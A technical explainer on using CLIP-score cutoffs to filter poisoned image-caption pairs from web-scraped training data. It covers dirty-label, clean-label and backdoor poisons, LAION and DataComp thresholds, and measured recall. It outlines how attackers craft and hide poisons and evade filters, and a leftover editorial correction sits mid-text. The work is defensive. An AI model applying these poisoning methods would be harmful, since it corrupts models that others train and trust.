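# CLIP-score cutoffs as a defense against poisoned image-caption pairs

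## What is a mismatched-caption poison?

A mismatched-caption poison is an image with a false caption that someone posts online, hoping an AI developer will collect it and train on it. The usual example, used from here on, is a photo of a cat captioned "a dog on the grass". One such pair has very little effect, but with enough of them in the training data, the model starts to confuse cats with dogs. Researchers mostly call this a "dirty-label" poison, a name from older work on classifiers, whose training images had labels instead of captions.

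The attack is possible because developers collect training data from the web. Models that connect images with language need far more examples than anyone could caption by hand, so dataset builders take images from web pages together with their alt-text, the short description that a page's author attaches to an image. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) put the training sets of well-known image generators at between 500 million and 5 billion images. They report that builders typically do little more than use an automated model to drop pairs whose captions are not descriptive enough or don't match the image well. For LAION and DataComp, two large public collections, that model is CLIP, and a pair is kept only if CLIP scores its image and text as similar enough. The builders adopted this rule to improve data quality. It also removes some planted pairs, but its success at improving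 data quality does not show how well it does this.

### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP learns by predicting which caption goes with which image, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has two neural networks. An image encoder *f* turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder *g* turns a text *t* into another list of the same length. The similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

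$$S(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

Training runs on batches of *N* pairs. Any of the *N* images could in principle go with any of the *N* texts, which makes *N*² combinations, and only *N* of those occurred on the web. The loss rewards high similarity for the *N* real pairs and low similarity for the other *N*² − *N*. Writing $S_{ij}$ for the similarity of image *i* and text *j*, it is

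$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{S_{ij}/T}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{S_{ji}/T}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to image *i*'s own text among all the texts in the batch. The second is the same thing with image and text swapped. *T* is a scaling constant, the temperature. (Papers often write τ for it. Here τ means something else, shortly.)

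Nothing in this formula refers to whether a caption is true. The only supervision, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out, is which text came with which image. The cat photo with the dog caption therefore counts as a real pair, and training pulls its two embeddings together like any others. In fact it pulls harder. If *p* is the first fraction, the derivative of −log *p* with respect to $S_{ii}$ is −(1 − *p*)/*T*, so a pair that the model already matches well contributes almost nothing, and a pair that it matches badly gets nearly the full push. (That is a consequence of the formula, not a measurement, and it only bites once the model has learned something about cats. At the very start of training every pair looks equally arbitrary.)

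A trained CLIP model can be used to test any pair by computing *S*, which is then called the CLIP score. The filter keeps the pair if *S*(*x*, *t*) ≥ τ and drops it otherwise. A dataset builder either fixes the cutoff τ as a number or derives it from the share of the pool to keep. The model that computes the scores is already trained, and it is easy to confuse with the new model that will train on the pairs the filter keeps.

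### Cats captioned as dogs, in several versions

Shan and colleagues describe the simplest version of the attack, which they aimed at image generators. The attacker picks a concept to damage ("dog") and an unrelated concept to replace it with ("cat"). The attacker then collects texts that mention dogs but not cats, collects images that show cats but not dogs, and pairs the texts with the images. A generator trained on enough of these pairs draws a cat when a user asks for a dog.

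With CLIP, the damage shows up in classification. To classify a photo, a user embeds candidate texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the text whose embedding is closest to the photo's. The attacker wants the embedding of a cat photo to be closest to that of "a photo of a dog".

The narrowest version targets a single image. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) choose a wrong label for one image *x′* and pair the image with many different captions that contain the label. In the running example, one cat photo would appear repeatedly, each time with a different sentence about dogs. The captions vary because training can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving the image's embedding towards the text's or the text's towards the image's, and only the first helps this attacker. With a single caption, training could do either,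 but with dozens, moving the one image's embedding is easier than moving every caption's.

That is a targeted poison, meaning a set of pairs that makes the model misread one chosen input or one chosen concept. The concept-wide attack on "dog" is also a targeted poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes targeted poisons that work from the text side, pairing sentences about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes so that an image search for sheep would return aeroplanes.

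A backdoor is a broader attack, in which the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to many different images and gives them all captions about dogs. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels on images of 224 by 224, about half a percent of the area. Because the images vary, the patch is the only feature that reliably goes with "dog". The trained model should then classify any image with the patch as a dog, even if it shows a cat or a lorry, and handle images without the patch normally. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, stress that the underlying images are random. A few may therefore really show dogs, and their captions would match even though the attacker intended a mismatch.

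In all of these a person who looked at image and caption side by side would notice that something was wrong. A matched-caption poison removes that clue. Shan and colleagues start from a real photo of a dog, *x*, with an honest caption about a dog, and generate an image of a cat, *a*, as an anchor. Then they search for a faint change δ to the dog photo that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|<p$$

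where *F* is the part of an image generator that extracts features from a picture, *D* measures distance between features, and *p* caps how visible the change may be. A person still sees a dog, captioned as a dog. To the generator in training, the features resemble those of a cat, and the word "dog" gets tied to them.

This is usually called "clean-label". Here, *matched* means that a person would judge the caption to fit the image. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) uses the same definition, although it deals with databases that a model consults rather than training data. A matched caption therefore need not have a high CLIP score, nor a mismatched one a low score, and how closely CLIP scores follow human judgment has to be measured.

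Sources disagree somewhat on whether matching the caption to the image weakens the attack. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors as stealthier than dirty-label ones but generally weaker. Shan and colleagues needed far fewer of their matched pairs than of their crude mismatched ones. These claims may well be compatible, because the second concerns targeted poisons rather than backdoors. Shan's group also chose the captions and anchor images of the matched pairs for maximum effect, so their comparison reflects that optimization as much as the difference in captions.

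### What the attacker can do

The attacker can do little more than post images and text on the web. Carlini and Terzis say that anyone able to post images online could carry out their attack, with little technical skill. Yang and colleagues imagine the attacker spreading poisons through social media. Alt-text is a convenient place for the false caption because, as Shan and colleagues note, a browser displays it only when the image fails to load, so ordinary visitors will not see that the cat is captioned as a dog. The attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit, or when, and has to accept that many of the poisons will never reach a training set. Depending on the attack, though, a few pairs among millions can be enough.

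In this line of work, the attacker cannot tamper with the training run itself. Some other attacks on CLIP assume that the attacker can, and a cutoff on data is of little use against them. The papers differ on what the attacker knows. Yang's attacker does not know the target model's architecture, while Zhang's knows the architecture, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker also knows the collection sources and any public defense, and has the resources to optimize each planted pair.

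That last assumption is the most worrying for a cutoff. If the scorer is a public CLIP model, the attacker can run it and score every pair before posting it.

### Why the score might catch the mismatch

A clean scorer has trained on many correctly matched pairs, so its encoders place photos of cats closer to texts about cats than to texts about dogs. It therefore gives the planted pair a low *S*. The attacker wants the new model to give that same combination a high *S*, so the attack needs pairs that a clean CLIP model rates as bad matches. These are the pairs that a score cutoff is meant to drop. Correcting the caption would raise the score, but a cat photo with a caption about a cat would not train the new model to make a false association.

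Yang and colleagues proposed this defense and tested its premise by scoring the pairs of one poisoned dataset with a CLIP model other than the one under attack. Clean pairs centered on a cosine distance (1 − *S*) of about 0.75, which is a score of about 0.25, and poisoned pairs on a distance of about 0.85, which is a score of about 0.15. Even good captions score far below 1. They set the threshold halfway between the two centers, at a score of 0.20. For a trainer who does not know which pairs are poisoned, they suggest labelling a random sample by hand and using it to choose the threshold.

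A cautious reader might not read too much into that gap, because the centers of two distributions don't show how far the distributions overlap. This caution is based on inference, not measurement.

*[Correction: the paragraph just above came out garbled and in the first person. Delete it and use the next one in its place.]*

That gap is encouraging, but the centers of the two distributions don't show how much they overlap. The gap is also likely to be narrower for other classes and datasets, though this is inferred, not measured. Sheep and aeroplanes have little in common, but cats and dogs are both furry pets, so a dog caption presumably fits a cat photo better than an aeroplane caption would. The dataset was also easy because people wrote its captions to describe the photos. Alt-text is messier, and clean pairs with poor captions will score low too. The argument also fails if the model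 that computes the scores was itself poisoned.

Carlini and Terzis warned in 2021 that automated cleaning only removes obvious noise and is "not intended to be a security mechanism." Their example was the removal of duplicate images, which an attacker can evade by adding faint noise to each copy. They were not writing about CLIP scores, but the warning also applies to a CLIP-score cutoff chosen for data quality. Such a cutoff is meant to remove the captions of careless web authors, who do not adjust them to get past it as an attacker would.

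### Recall, clean loss, precision and attack success

Two probabilities describe what a cutoff does to a pool:

$$\text{recall}=\Pr[S(x,t)<\tau\mid\text{poison}],\qquad \text{clean loss}=\Pr[S(x,t)<\tau\mid\text{clean}]$$

Recall is the share of poisons that the cutoff removes, and clean loss is the share of clean pairs it removes. Li and colleagues call these Poison Recall and Clean FPR (false positive rate). Raising τ never lowers either figure, so neither means much without the other. A filter that discarded 30% of the pool at random would have a recall and a clean loss of about 30% each, so a cutoff is useful against poisons only to the extent that its recall exceeds its clean loss.

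Precision is the share of removed pairs that are poisons. Unlike the other two it depends on how common poisons are. If they make up a fraction π of the pool, and *R* and *C* stand for recall and clean loss, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)C}$$

High precision in a laboratory test is a poor guide to precision on a web crawl, where poisons can be much rarer. For example, a hypothetical cutoff might have a recall of 90% and a clean loss of 10%. In a test set that is half poison, its precision is 90%. In a pool of one million pairs with 100 poisons, the same cutoff removes 90 poisons and 99,990 clean pairs, so its precision is below one in a thousand.

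The attack success rate is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted, but researchers measure it in different ways. For their single-photo attack, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the fraction that misclassified the chosen photo as the attacker intended. For backdoors, researchers usually count images within one model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), for example, uses the percentage of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label. A 40% rate therefore means that the attack worked on 40% of the models in the first case and on 40% of the images with the trigger in the second. Shan and colleagues count generated images that fail to show the requested concept, a rate that reached 8% even for their unpoisoned generators.

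A low attack success rate after filtering is also not evidence that the filter works if the attack fails without it. Li and colleagues tested one such attack, CorruptEncoder, which succeeded only 0.02% of the time with no defense, and they treat it as a control.

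## How are the cutoffs for LAION and DataComp set?

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, set its first cutoff by having people inspect image-caption pairs. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) chose the cutoff for *DataComp*, a benchmark of filtering methods, by training models on differently filtered data and keeping the rule that produced the best ones. Neither group tested its cutoff on poisoned pairs.

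### LAION uses a fixed score

LAION's pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe software that finds every image tag with alt-text in Common Crawl's metadata files and downloads the image. It drops the pair if the alt-text has fewer than five characters or the image file is smaller than 5 KB, and it removes duplicates by comparing image addresses and alt-texts. Then it computes CLIP scores and drops pairs that score below 0.3. That left 413 million pairs. The only justification the researchers give for 0.3 is that they chose it "based on human inspections".

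The cat photo captioned "a dog on the grass" has no trouble with the early steps. The caption is 18 characters long, and an attacker who posts the photo at several addresses with varied captions has no duplicates to remove. Only the score compares the image with the text. (The one-word caption "dog" would fail the length rule. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) uses that very word as an example of the useful text that such rules throw away.)

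For the much larger LAION-5B, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) added a language detector and used two scorers. They scored English pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, using a cutoff of 0.28, and all other pairs with another group's multilingual CLIP model, using a cutoff of 0.26. The second group includes pairs whose language the detector could not identify, often short product or place names.

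ViT-B/32 is one of the smaller CLIP models. OpenAI released larger ones, including ViT-L/14, after the project had started, and the LAION team kept using B/32 for consistency. B/32 is also much faster. The team measured about 1,800 samples per second on one GPU, compared with 312 for L/14.

LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them English. The LAION team reports that the cutoff removed around 90% of the original 50 billion images. That figure probably overstates the cutoff's effect, for reasons that are clearer from DataComp's numbers.

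### DataComp keeps a share of the pool

Gadre and colleagues also started from Common Crawl. They extracted about 88 billion distinct pairs of image URL and alt-text, tried to download 40 billion of the images, and got 16.8 billion. Removing sexual and otherwise unsafe content left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of their test images left 13.1 billion. They randomly sampled 12.8 billion of those to form a pool they named CommonPool.

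DataComp held the model, the training code and the amount of training fixed, and varied only the filter. It tested each trained model on the same 38 tasks, which range from recognizing everyday objects to finding the right caption for a photo. Among filters that used only CLIP score, keeping roughly the top 30% of pairs worked best. Larger random subsets always did better than smaller ones, so the gain came from which pairs the filter kept, not from having fewer of them.

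The released dataset, DataComp-1B, combines that rule with a filter on the images. The second filter keeps English captions of at least two words and six characters, then sorts the images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP embeddings. It keeps an image only if its cluster is the nearest one to some training image from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. A pair has to pass both filters. The results on the full pool were:

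| Rule | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| LAION's English rule (B/32 score above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 0.636 |
| Top 30% by L/14 score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| Top 30% by L/14 score, plus image filter | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 0.663 |

The image filter should do little against the running example. It checks whether the picture resembles something in ImageNet, which has many pictures of cats, and it checks the caption only for language and length. Any protection against mismatched captions has to come from the CLIP score.

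Training on a smaller dataset also means repeating each pair more often. Every model in the table was trained on 12.8 billion samples, so a dataset of 1.4 billion pairs was repeated about nine times, and any poisoned pair that passed the filter would have been repeated as often. The combined rule is not best at every scale. On a pool of 12.8 million pairs, filtering by CLIP score alone gave an average performance of 0.173, compared with 0.144 for the combined rule.

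For the share of pairs that LAION's cutoff itself removed, 70% looks like a better guess than 90%. On CommonPool, a B/32 cutoff of 0.281 removes 70% of the pairs. LAION's rule removes about 90% there because it also requires English captions, but LAION-5B as a whole has no such requirement. The LAION team's 50 billion is probably a count of images listed in Common Crawl, as their datasheet suggests, many of which never downloaded. If LAION's downloads failed as often as DataComp's, about 21 billion pairs would have reached the later steps, and 5.85 billion is 28% of that. This estimate is rough because the crawls differ, as does the scorer for other languages.

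### The same score means different things under different scorers

Gadre and colleagues scored CommonPool with both of OpenAI's models and published the cutoff that corresponds to each share of the pool:

| Share of CommonPool kept | Cutoff under B/32 | Cutoff under L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
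| 1% | 0.384 | 0.364 |

A cutoff of 0.28 keeps about 30% of the pool under B/32 but only 10–20% under L/14. DataComp's L/14 cutoff of 0.243 would keep more than half the pool under B/32. Subtracting a constant doesn't convert one scale to the other, because the two columns differ by 0.020 in the bottom row and by 0.064 in the top row.

(The same published table has rows for English captions only, and two of them look swapped. They give 7.4% kept at 0.28 and 10.2% at 0.30 under B/32, but a stricter cutoff cannot keep more pairs. The 1.3 billion pairs that LAION's rule kept are 10.2% of the pool, so that figure presumably belongs to 0.28.)

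The scales differ because CLIP's loss does not pin them down. Add the same constant *c* to every similarity in a batch, and the probability that the model assigns to the right text stays the same:

$$\frac{e^{(S_{ii}+c)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(S_{ij}+c)/T}}=\frac{e^{S_{ii}/T}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/T}}$$

Multiplying every similarity by a constant also leaves the loss unchanged if the temperature *T* grows by the same factor, and CLIP models learn *T* during training. The loss therefore depends on how far real pairs score above the alternatives, measured in units of *T*, and not on whether a good match scores 0.25 or 0.35. The actual scores depend on the architecture, the data and the training run.

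LAION's cutoff of 0.26 for other languages is not necessarily more lenient than its 0.28 for English, because different models computed the two scores. The scores in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where clean pairs centered on about 0.25 and poisons on about 0.15, may not be comparable with LAION's either. If their scorer had the same scale as LAION's, a cutoff of 0.28 would have removed nearly all of the poisons and more than half of the clean pairs.

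Scorers can also disagree about which pairs are good, and rescaling the scores won't fix that. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a paper on filtering for DataComp, includes examples that one scorer accepted and another rejected. An image with the alt-text "Tony Perry" scored 0.277 under CLIP with the image mirrored, but 0.0005 under BLIP-ITM, a model trained to judge whether a text matches an image. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common these disagreements are.

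### Fixed values and percentiles

A fixed cutoff stays the same whatever else is in the pool. With a percentile, the builder chooses the share *k* to keep, and the pool determines the cutoff:

$$\Pr_{\text{pool}}\big[S(x,t)\ge \tau_k\big]=k$$

A percentile cutoff has the practical advantage of adapting to the scorer. Keeping the top 30% gives a dataset of the same size under B/32 and L/14, though not the same pairs. However, whether a pair is kept then depends on the other pairs in the pool. If a builder discards the lower half of CommonPool by L/14 score and then keeps the top 30% of the rest, the result is the top 15% of the original pool, and the cutoff rises from 0.243 to roughly 0.28.

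More realistic changes to the pool also move the cutoff. In DataComp's smallest pool, the image filter alone keeps about 3 million pairs, and 1.4 million of those are also in the top 30% of the whole pool by CLIP score. If Gadre and colleagues had applied the image filter first and then kept the top 30%, they would have ended up with 0.9 million pairs and a stricter cutoff. CommonPool and LAION-5B are lists of web addresses, so someone who downloads either of them years later gets a smaller pool because some links are dead. If the missing images did not have typical scores, the cutoff for the top 30% of the remaining pairs will be different.

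An attacker can do little to move a percentile cutoff. If someone planted 100 pairs that all scored above it, a top-30% rule would keep 30 more pairs in total, so the planted pairs would displace 70 of the 3.8 billion existing ones. A percentile also doesn't hide the cutoff particularly well. An attacker who can run the scorer knows exactly whether a pair passes LAION's cutoff of 0.28. For DataComp, the attacker has to estimate the cutoff, but Gadre and colleagues report a value of 0.243 and distribute the score of every pair in the pool.

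A percentile cutoff approximately fixes clean loss, the share of clean pairs discarded, which is one of the two probabilities that matter for defense. Nearly every pair in a web crawl is clean, so a rule that keeps the top 30% has a clean loss of almost 70%. The rule helps against poisons only if its recall, the share of poisoned pairs it removes, is higher than that.

### What the builders were optimizing

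Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this kind of filtering in *Who's in and who's out?* and describe all of these cutoffs as chosen to do well on particular benchmarks. That is clearly true of DataComp. It does not fit well with the original account of LAION-400M, in which people inspected pairs and picked 0.3, although the LAION team later trained models on the data as a check. Hong and colleagues also note that OpenAI's documentation for CLIP lists any deployed use as out of scope, and they count filtering data for a deployed model as a deployed use.

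None of these tests could have shown whether a cutoff was a good defense against poisoning. A targeted poison or a backdoor leaves the model's behavior on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, and a few hundred poisons among billions of pairs would not change an average over 38 benchmarks. The best cutoff for accuracy might also be a good one for security, but nobody chose it for that purpose.

Gadre and colleagues took one precaution against poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, which lets anyone who downloads CommonPool later detect an image that has changed since the researchers scored it. The hashes don't help detect pairs that were already false when the crawler found them. The LAION-5B pipeline removes "potentially malicious" images before scoring, but the paper doesn't define the term, and nothing suggests that it covers false captions.

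### Practice in 2025 and 2026

CLIP-score filtering is still a strong baseline on DataComp. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) proposes selecting data by how informative the text is, but reports that this does not outperform the CLIP score on the benchmark's smallest pool. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the top 30% by L/14 score as their strongest baseline on the same task. Claude Code, a coding agent that could revise its own filter over repeated training runs, beat that baseline by a clear margin.

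Video researchers have adopted the method. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *ReSpec*, call thresholding a similarity score a "commonly used technique" and cite a video dataset that uses a CLIP cutoff of 0.26. That dataset scores each clip by its best-matching frame, which will tend to score higher than a randomly chosen one, so the 0.26 cutoff is presumably looser for clips than for single photos under the same scorer.

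Kim and colleagues also list several replacements for the plain CLIP score. T-MARS masks any text in the image before scoring, because CLIP can give a high score to a picture that just has its caption printed on it. SIEVE generates a new caption for the image and compares it with the alt-text. A third method replaces the cosine similarity with a score modelled on CLIP's training loss and adds a measure of similarity to data from the intended tasks. Other dataset builders train a model specifically for filtering, as in Data Filtering Networks. However, Hong and colleagues cite a finding that filtering with a stronger CLIP model sometimes produces a weaker trained model.

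Unlike LAION and DataComp, Meta's researchers have dropped the CLIP score. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *MetaCLIP 2* that filtering with someone else's CLIP model resembles distillation, so the new dataset inherits the old model's preferences. In their NeurIPS 2025 talk, *Multimodal Data Foundation at Industry Scale*, Xu and Li called CLIP filters "unnecessary or harmful". They describe a pipeline that handles more than 100 billion pairs, and list Llama and the image-segmentation model SAM 3 among the systems that build on their data work.

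MetaCLIP selects pairs by their text. It starts from a list of about 500,000 words, phrases and titles, taken from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, and finds which entries occur in each alt-text. If fewer than *t* pairs in the pool match an entry, MetaCLIP keeps them all. If *n* pairs match and *n* is larger than *t*, it keeps each with probability *t*/*n*, which limits how far common subjects outnumber rare ones. The English version used *t* = 170,000. At that setting, if 17 million pairs matched a word, MetaCLIP would sample about 1% of them.

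Languages' pools differ so much in size that a single fixed *t* suits some badly, so Chuang and colleagues set a relative one, choosing *t* for each language so that rare entries account for 6% of all matches. Their largest model trained this way reached 81.3% on ImageNet, so good accuracy doesn't require a CLIP-score filter. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) balances images as well as text by combining MetaCLIP's text selection with image clustering.

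MetaCLIP is a weaker defense than a CLIP-score cutoff against mismatched-caption poisons because it never compares the image with the text. It treats a cat photo captioned "a dog on the grass" exactly like a real photo of a dog with the same caption. Among captions that match the same entries, its sampling therefore removes the same fraction of poisoned pairs as clean pairs, so recall equals clean loss. An attacker could probably avoid removal altogether by adding one obscure word from Wikipedia to the false caption, because MetaCLIP always keeps a pair that matches a rare entry.

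## How many mismatched poisons does a cutoff remove?

A cutoff removes most mismatched poisons if their captions are plainly wrong. In the tests that measured recall directly, it removed 89–100% of crudely mismatched poisons, but also roughly 5–10% of the clean pairs. However, there are only a handful of such tests, and their clean pairs came from already cleaned datasets. None ran a cutoff on a raw web crawl, which is where LAION and DataComp use one.

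### Sheep captions on aeroplane photos

Yang and colleagues ran one full test of their proposed filter. They poisoned a dataset, filtered it, trained on the result and checked whether the attack still worked. The dataset, Flickr-PASCAL, had about 161,000 pairs with human-written captions. They added 125 poisons (0.08%), each pairing a caption about sheep with a photo of an aeroplane. They fine-tuned an existing CLIP model on the mixture for ten epochs, then used new captions about sheep to search 500 test photos, 25 of which showed aeroplanes.

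For the filter, they used a clean ViT-B/16 as the scorer and dropped pairs below their threshold of 0.20. Then they repeated the fine-tuning.

| Training data | Searches with an aeroplane in the top 10 | Average rank of the best aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no filter | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Poisoned, then filtered | 1.6% | 49.6 |
| No attack | 20.0% | 51.0 |

If the model had ranked the photos at random, the best of the 25 aeroplanes would have come about 19th on average. A rank near 50 means that the model correctly scores aeroplanes as a bad match for sheep. The filtered model probably does better than the "no attack" row in the middle column because that row seems to use randomly chosen captions, about one in twenty of which would be about aeroplanes. Ordinary searches were almost as accurate after filtering, with the right photo in the top ten for 97.0% of captions, compared with 97.1%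 for a model trained on clean data.

This shows that the filter stopped the attack, but not how many poisons it removed. Yang and colleagues report neither recall nor clean loss, even in the appendix with the full results. Another of their experiments gives a rough lower bound on recall. With a poisoning rate of only 0.03%, or about 50 pairs, the best aeroplane ranked about 6th. If 50 poisons had survived the filter, the rank should have been near 6 rather than 50, so fewer probably survived, which would put recall above 60%. They also tried the attack on every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes, but report the filter's results only for sheep and aeroplanes, which are easy to tell apart.

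In September 2026, Li and colleagues reran Yang's attack on COCO, another collection of photos with human-written captions, and tested a CLIP-score cutoff as one of the baselines for their own filter, TraceGuard. The cutoff removed 99.7% of the poisons and 4.7% of the clean pairs. They followed the original attack's settings, so the poisons presumably paired photos of dogs with captions about boats.

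Another test repeated both attacks by Carlini and Terzis on 100,000 pairs from CC3M, a cleaned-up collection of web images and alt-text. The cutoff removed every poison aimed at a single photo, along with 4.8% of the clean pairs. For the backdoor with a small patch, it removed 97.4% of the poisons and 4.6% of the clean pairs. It may have missed some backdoor poisons because their randomly chosen images happened to match the attacker's caption.

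The losses of clean pairs are consistent with a rule that drops the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset. In Yang's original COCO attack, 0.24% of the pairs were poisons, so removing 99.7% of the poisons and 4.7% of the clean pairs removes about 5% of the total. Nearly all of these plainly mismatched poisons were therefore among the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs.

Li reports two very different results for BadCLIP, a backdoor with an optimized trigger. In the main comparison, the cutoff removed 97.7% of the poisons and 3.6% of the clean pairs. In a separate experiment, a CLIP-score threshold that removed 5% of the clean pairs caught only 2% of the poisons. The second experiment used poisons with natural-looking captions, and perhaps the first did not. Because the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, any estimate for mismatched captions should leave BadCLIP out.

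### Why LAION flatters the 89% figure

The lowest recall comes from the dirty-label test by Shan and colleagues. They made 300 poisons for each concept under attack, including art styles as well as objects, and scored them with an image-text alignment model, presumably CLIP. At a clean loss of 10%, the filter caught 89% of the poisons. (They also report a precision of 91%, which implies that about half of the test pairs were poisons. Their optimized images, whose captions look right, were much harder to catch, with a recall of 47%.)

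The clean pairs came from LAION, whose builders had already removed pairs below their own cutoff, so the 10% was a share of the pairs that remained. Suppose the scorer was ViT-B/32, which LAION used for English. On DataComp's raw pool, a B/32 cutoff of 0.281 keeps 30% of the pairs. Removing a tenth of those leaves 27% of the pool, which corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.287. On a raw crawl, that cutoff would still catch 89% of the same poisons, because recall depends only on the poisons' scores, but it would also remove about 73% of the clean pairs.

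With a different scorer, the clean loss would probably be somewhat lower, because the two models would disagree about some pairs. Either way, the loss on a raw crawl would be far above 10%. To lose only 10% of DataComp's raw pool, a builder would need a B/32 cutoff of about 0.193, and recall would fall below 89%, though the test doesn't show how far below.

The result is more encouraging for a builder who already uses LAION's cutoff to improve quality, and so has accepted losing about 70% of the pool. If the scorers match, the cutoff would catch slightly under 89% of Shan's poisons, and Li's results suggest it would catch nearly all of the cruder ones.

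### What higher recall costs

One measured point can give a rough idea of the whole trade-off, if we assume that clean and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Let μ_c and μ_p be their means, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Then

$$\text{recall}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu_p}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{clean loss}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu_c}{\sigma}\right)$$

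Inverting Φ and subtracting removes the cutoff τ:

$$d=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{\sigma}=\Phi^{-1}(\text{recall})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean loss})$$

For 89% recall at 10% clean loss, *d* is 1.23 + 1.28, or about 2.5 standard deviations. Li's results give 3.6 for the patch backdoor and 4.4 for Yang's attack on COCO. The table extrapolates from each of those points to the clean loss at higher levels of recall:

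| Recall wanted | Shan's dirty-label poisons | Patch backdoor | Yang's attack on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 43% | 10% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 72% | 29% | 10% |

These clean losses are estimates based on an assumption, not measurements. The assumption matters most in the bottom row, which depends on the extreme tails of the distributions. A test with 300 poisons per concept provides little evidence about a recall of 99.9%, at which fewer than one poison in 300 would survive.

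A cutoff could remove more clean data if the tails of the real score distributions differ from those of a normal curve. If 1% of the planted captions happen to describe their images, those pairs will score like clean ones, and reaching 99.9% recall will mean discarding most of the clean data, however well the other poisons separate. LAION's scores also fit a normal curve poorly, because the original cutoff removed their lower tail. If we again assume that the scorer was B/32 and that the poisons' scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, going from 89% to 99% recall would mean raising the cutoff from 0.287 to about 0.320. By DataComp's figures, that would remove about 60% of LAION instead of 43%.

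The normal curve could also overstate how many clean pairs must be discarded to remove the poison. Poison scores might never exceed a certain value, for example, if every caption names something clearly absent from the image. A cutoff just above that value would remove every poisoned pair.

### Near misses are harder to catch

The separation *d* shrinks when the false caption is close to the truth. *LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan et al., 2024) provides the best evidence, although it studied labelling errors rather than attacks. As a baseline for its own method, it tested how well CLIP similarity alone separates wrong labels and captions from right ones. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pair has a lower similarity than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% for random guessing.

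The last column gives recall at 10% clean loss, calculated from AUROC rather than measured by the researchers. The calculation uses the same normal assumption, under which AUROC equals Φ(*d*/√2).

| Images and text | Source of the errors | AUROC | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 broad classes | Human labellers | 92.2% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 narrower classes | Human labellers | 80.8% | 48% |
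| Cars, labelled by model and year | Web labels | 69.8% | 29% |
| Flickr30k photos and captions | Swapped captions | 94.8% | 85% |
| COCO photos and captions | Swapped captions | 93.8% | 81% |
| Film posters and plot summaries | Swapped summaries | 85.1% | 58% |
| Chest X-rays and reports | Swapped reports | 64.1% | 22% |

The first three rows show fairly well how the closeness of the wrong label to the right one affects detection. Someone who mislabels a car usually picks a similar car, and that mistake is hard to detect with CLIP. A cat photo with a dog caption should be easier to catch than a car photo with the wrong model year. The datasets also differ in other ways, so closeness doesn't explain the whole drop.

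The rest of the caption also affects the score. If a photo shows a cat sitting on grass, most of the caption "a dog on the grass" is true. *FINEMATCH* (2024), a dataset of captions with a few wrong details, has average CLIP scores between 0.30 and 0.35. If those scores are on the same scale as LAION's, its average wrong caption would pass LAION's cutoff.

False pairs can also be chosen so that CLIP can't tell them from true ones. *NewsCLIPpings* (2021) matched news captions with the wrong photos, found that the false pairs had a different distribution of CLIP scores, and then selected pairs to even out the difference. Given a caption, its real photo and a false one, CLIP picks the real photo 50% of the time, by design.

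CLIP similarity looks less effective at finding natural caption errors than at finding swapped captions. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked the 200 pairs it ranked as most suspicious in each of Flickr30k and COCO, without adding any errors to the datasets. Only 32.5% of the Flickr30k pairs and 19.5% of the COCO pairs were really wrong. These percentages measure precision, which is low partly because real errors are rare in carefully captioned datasets. Recall is unknown because nobody counted the errors among the remaining pairs.

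### A scorer has to know the subject

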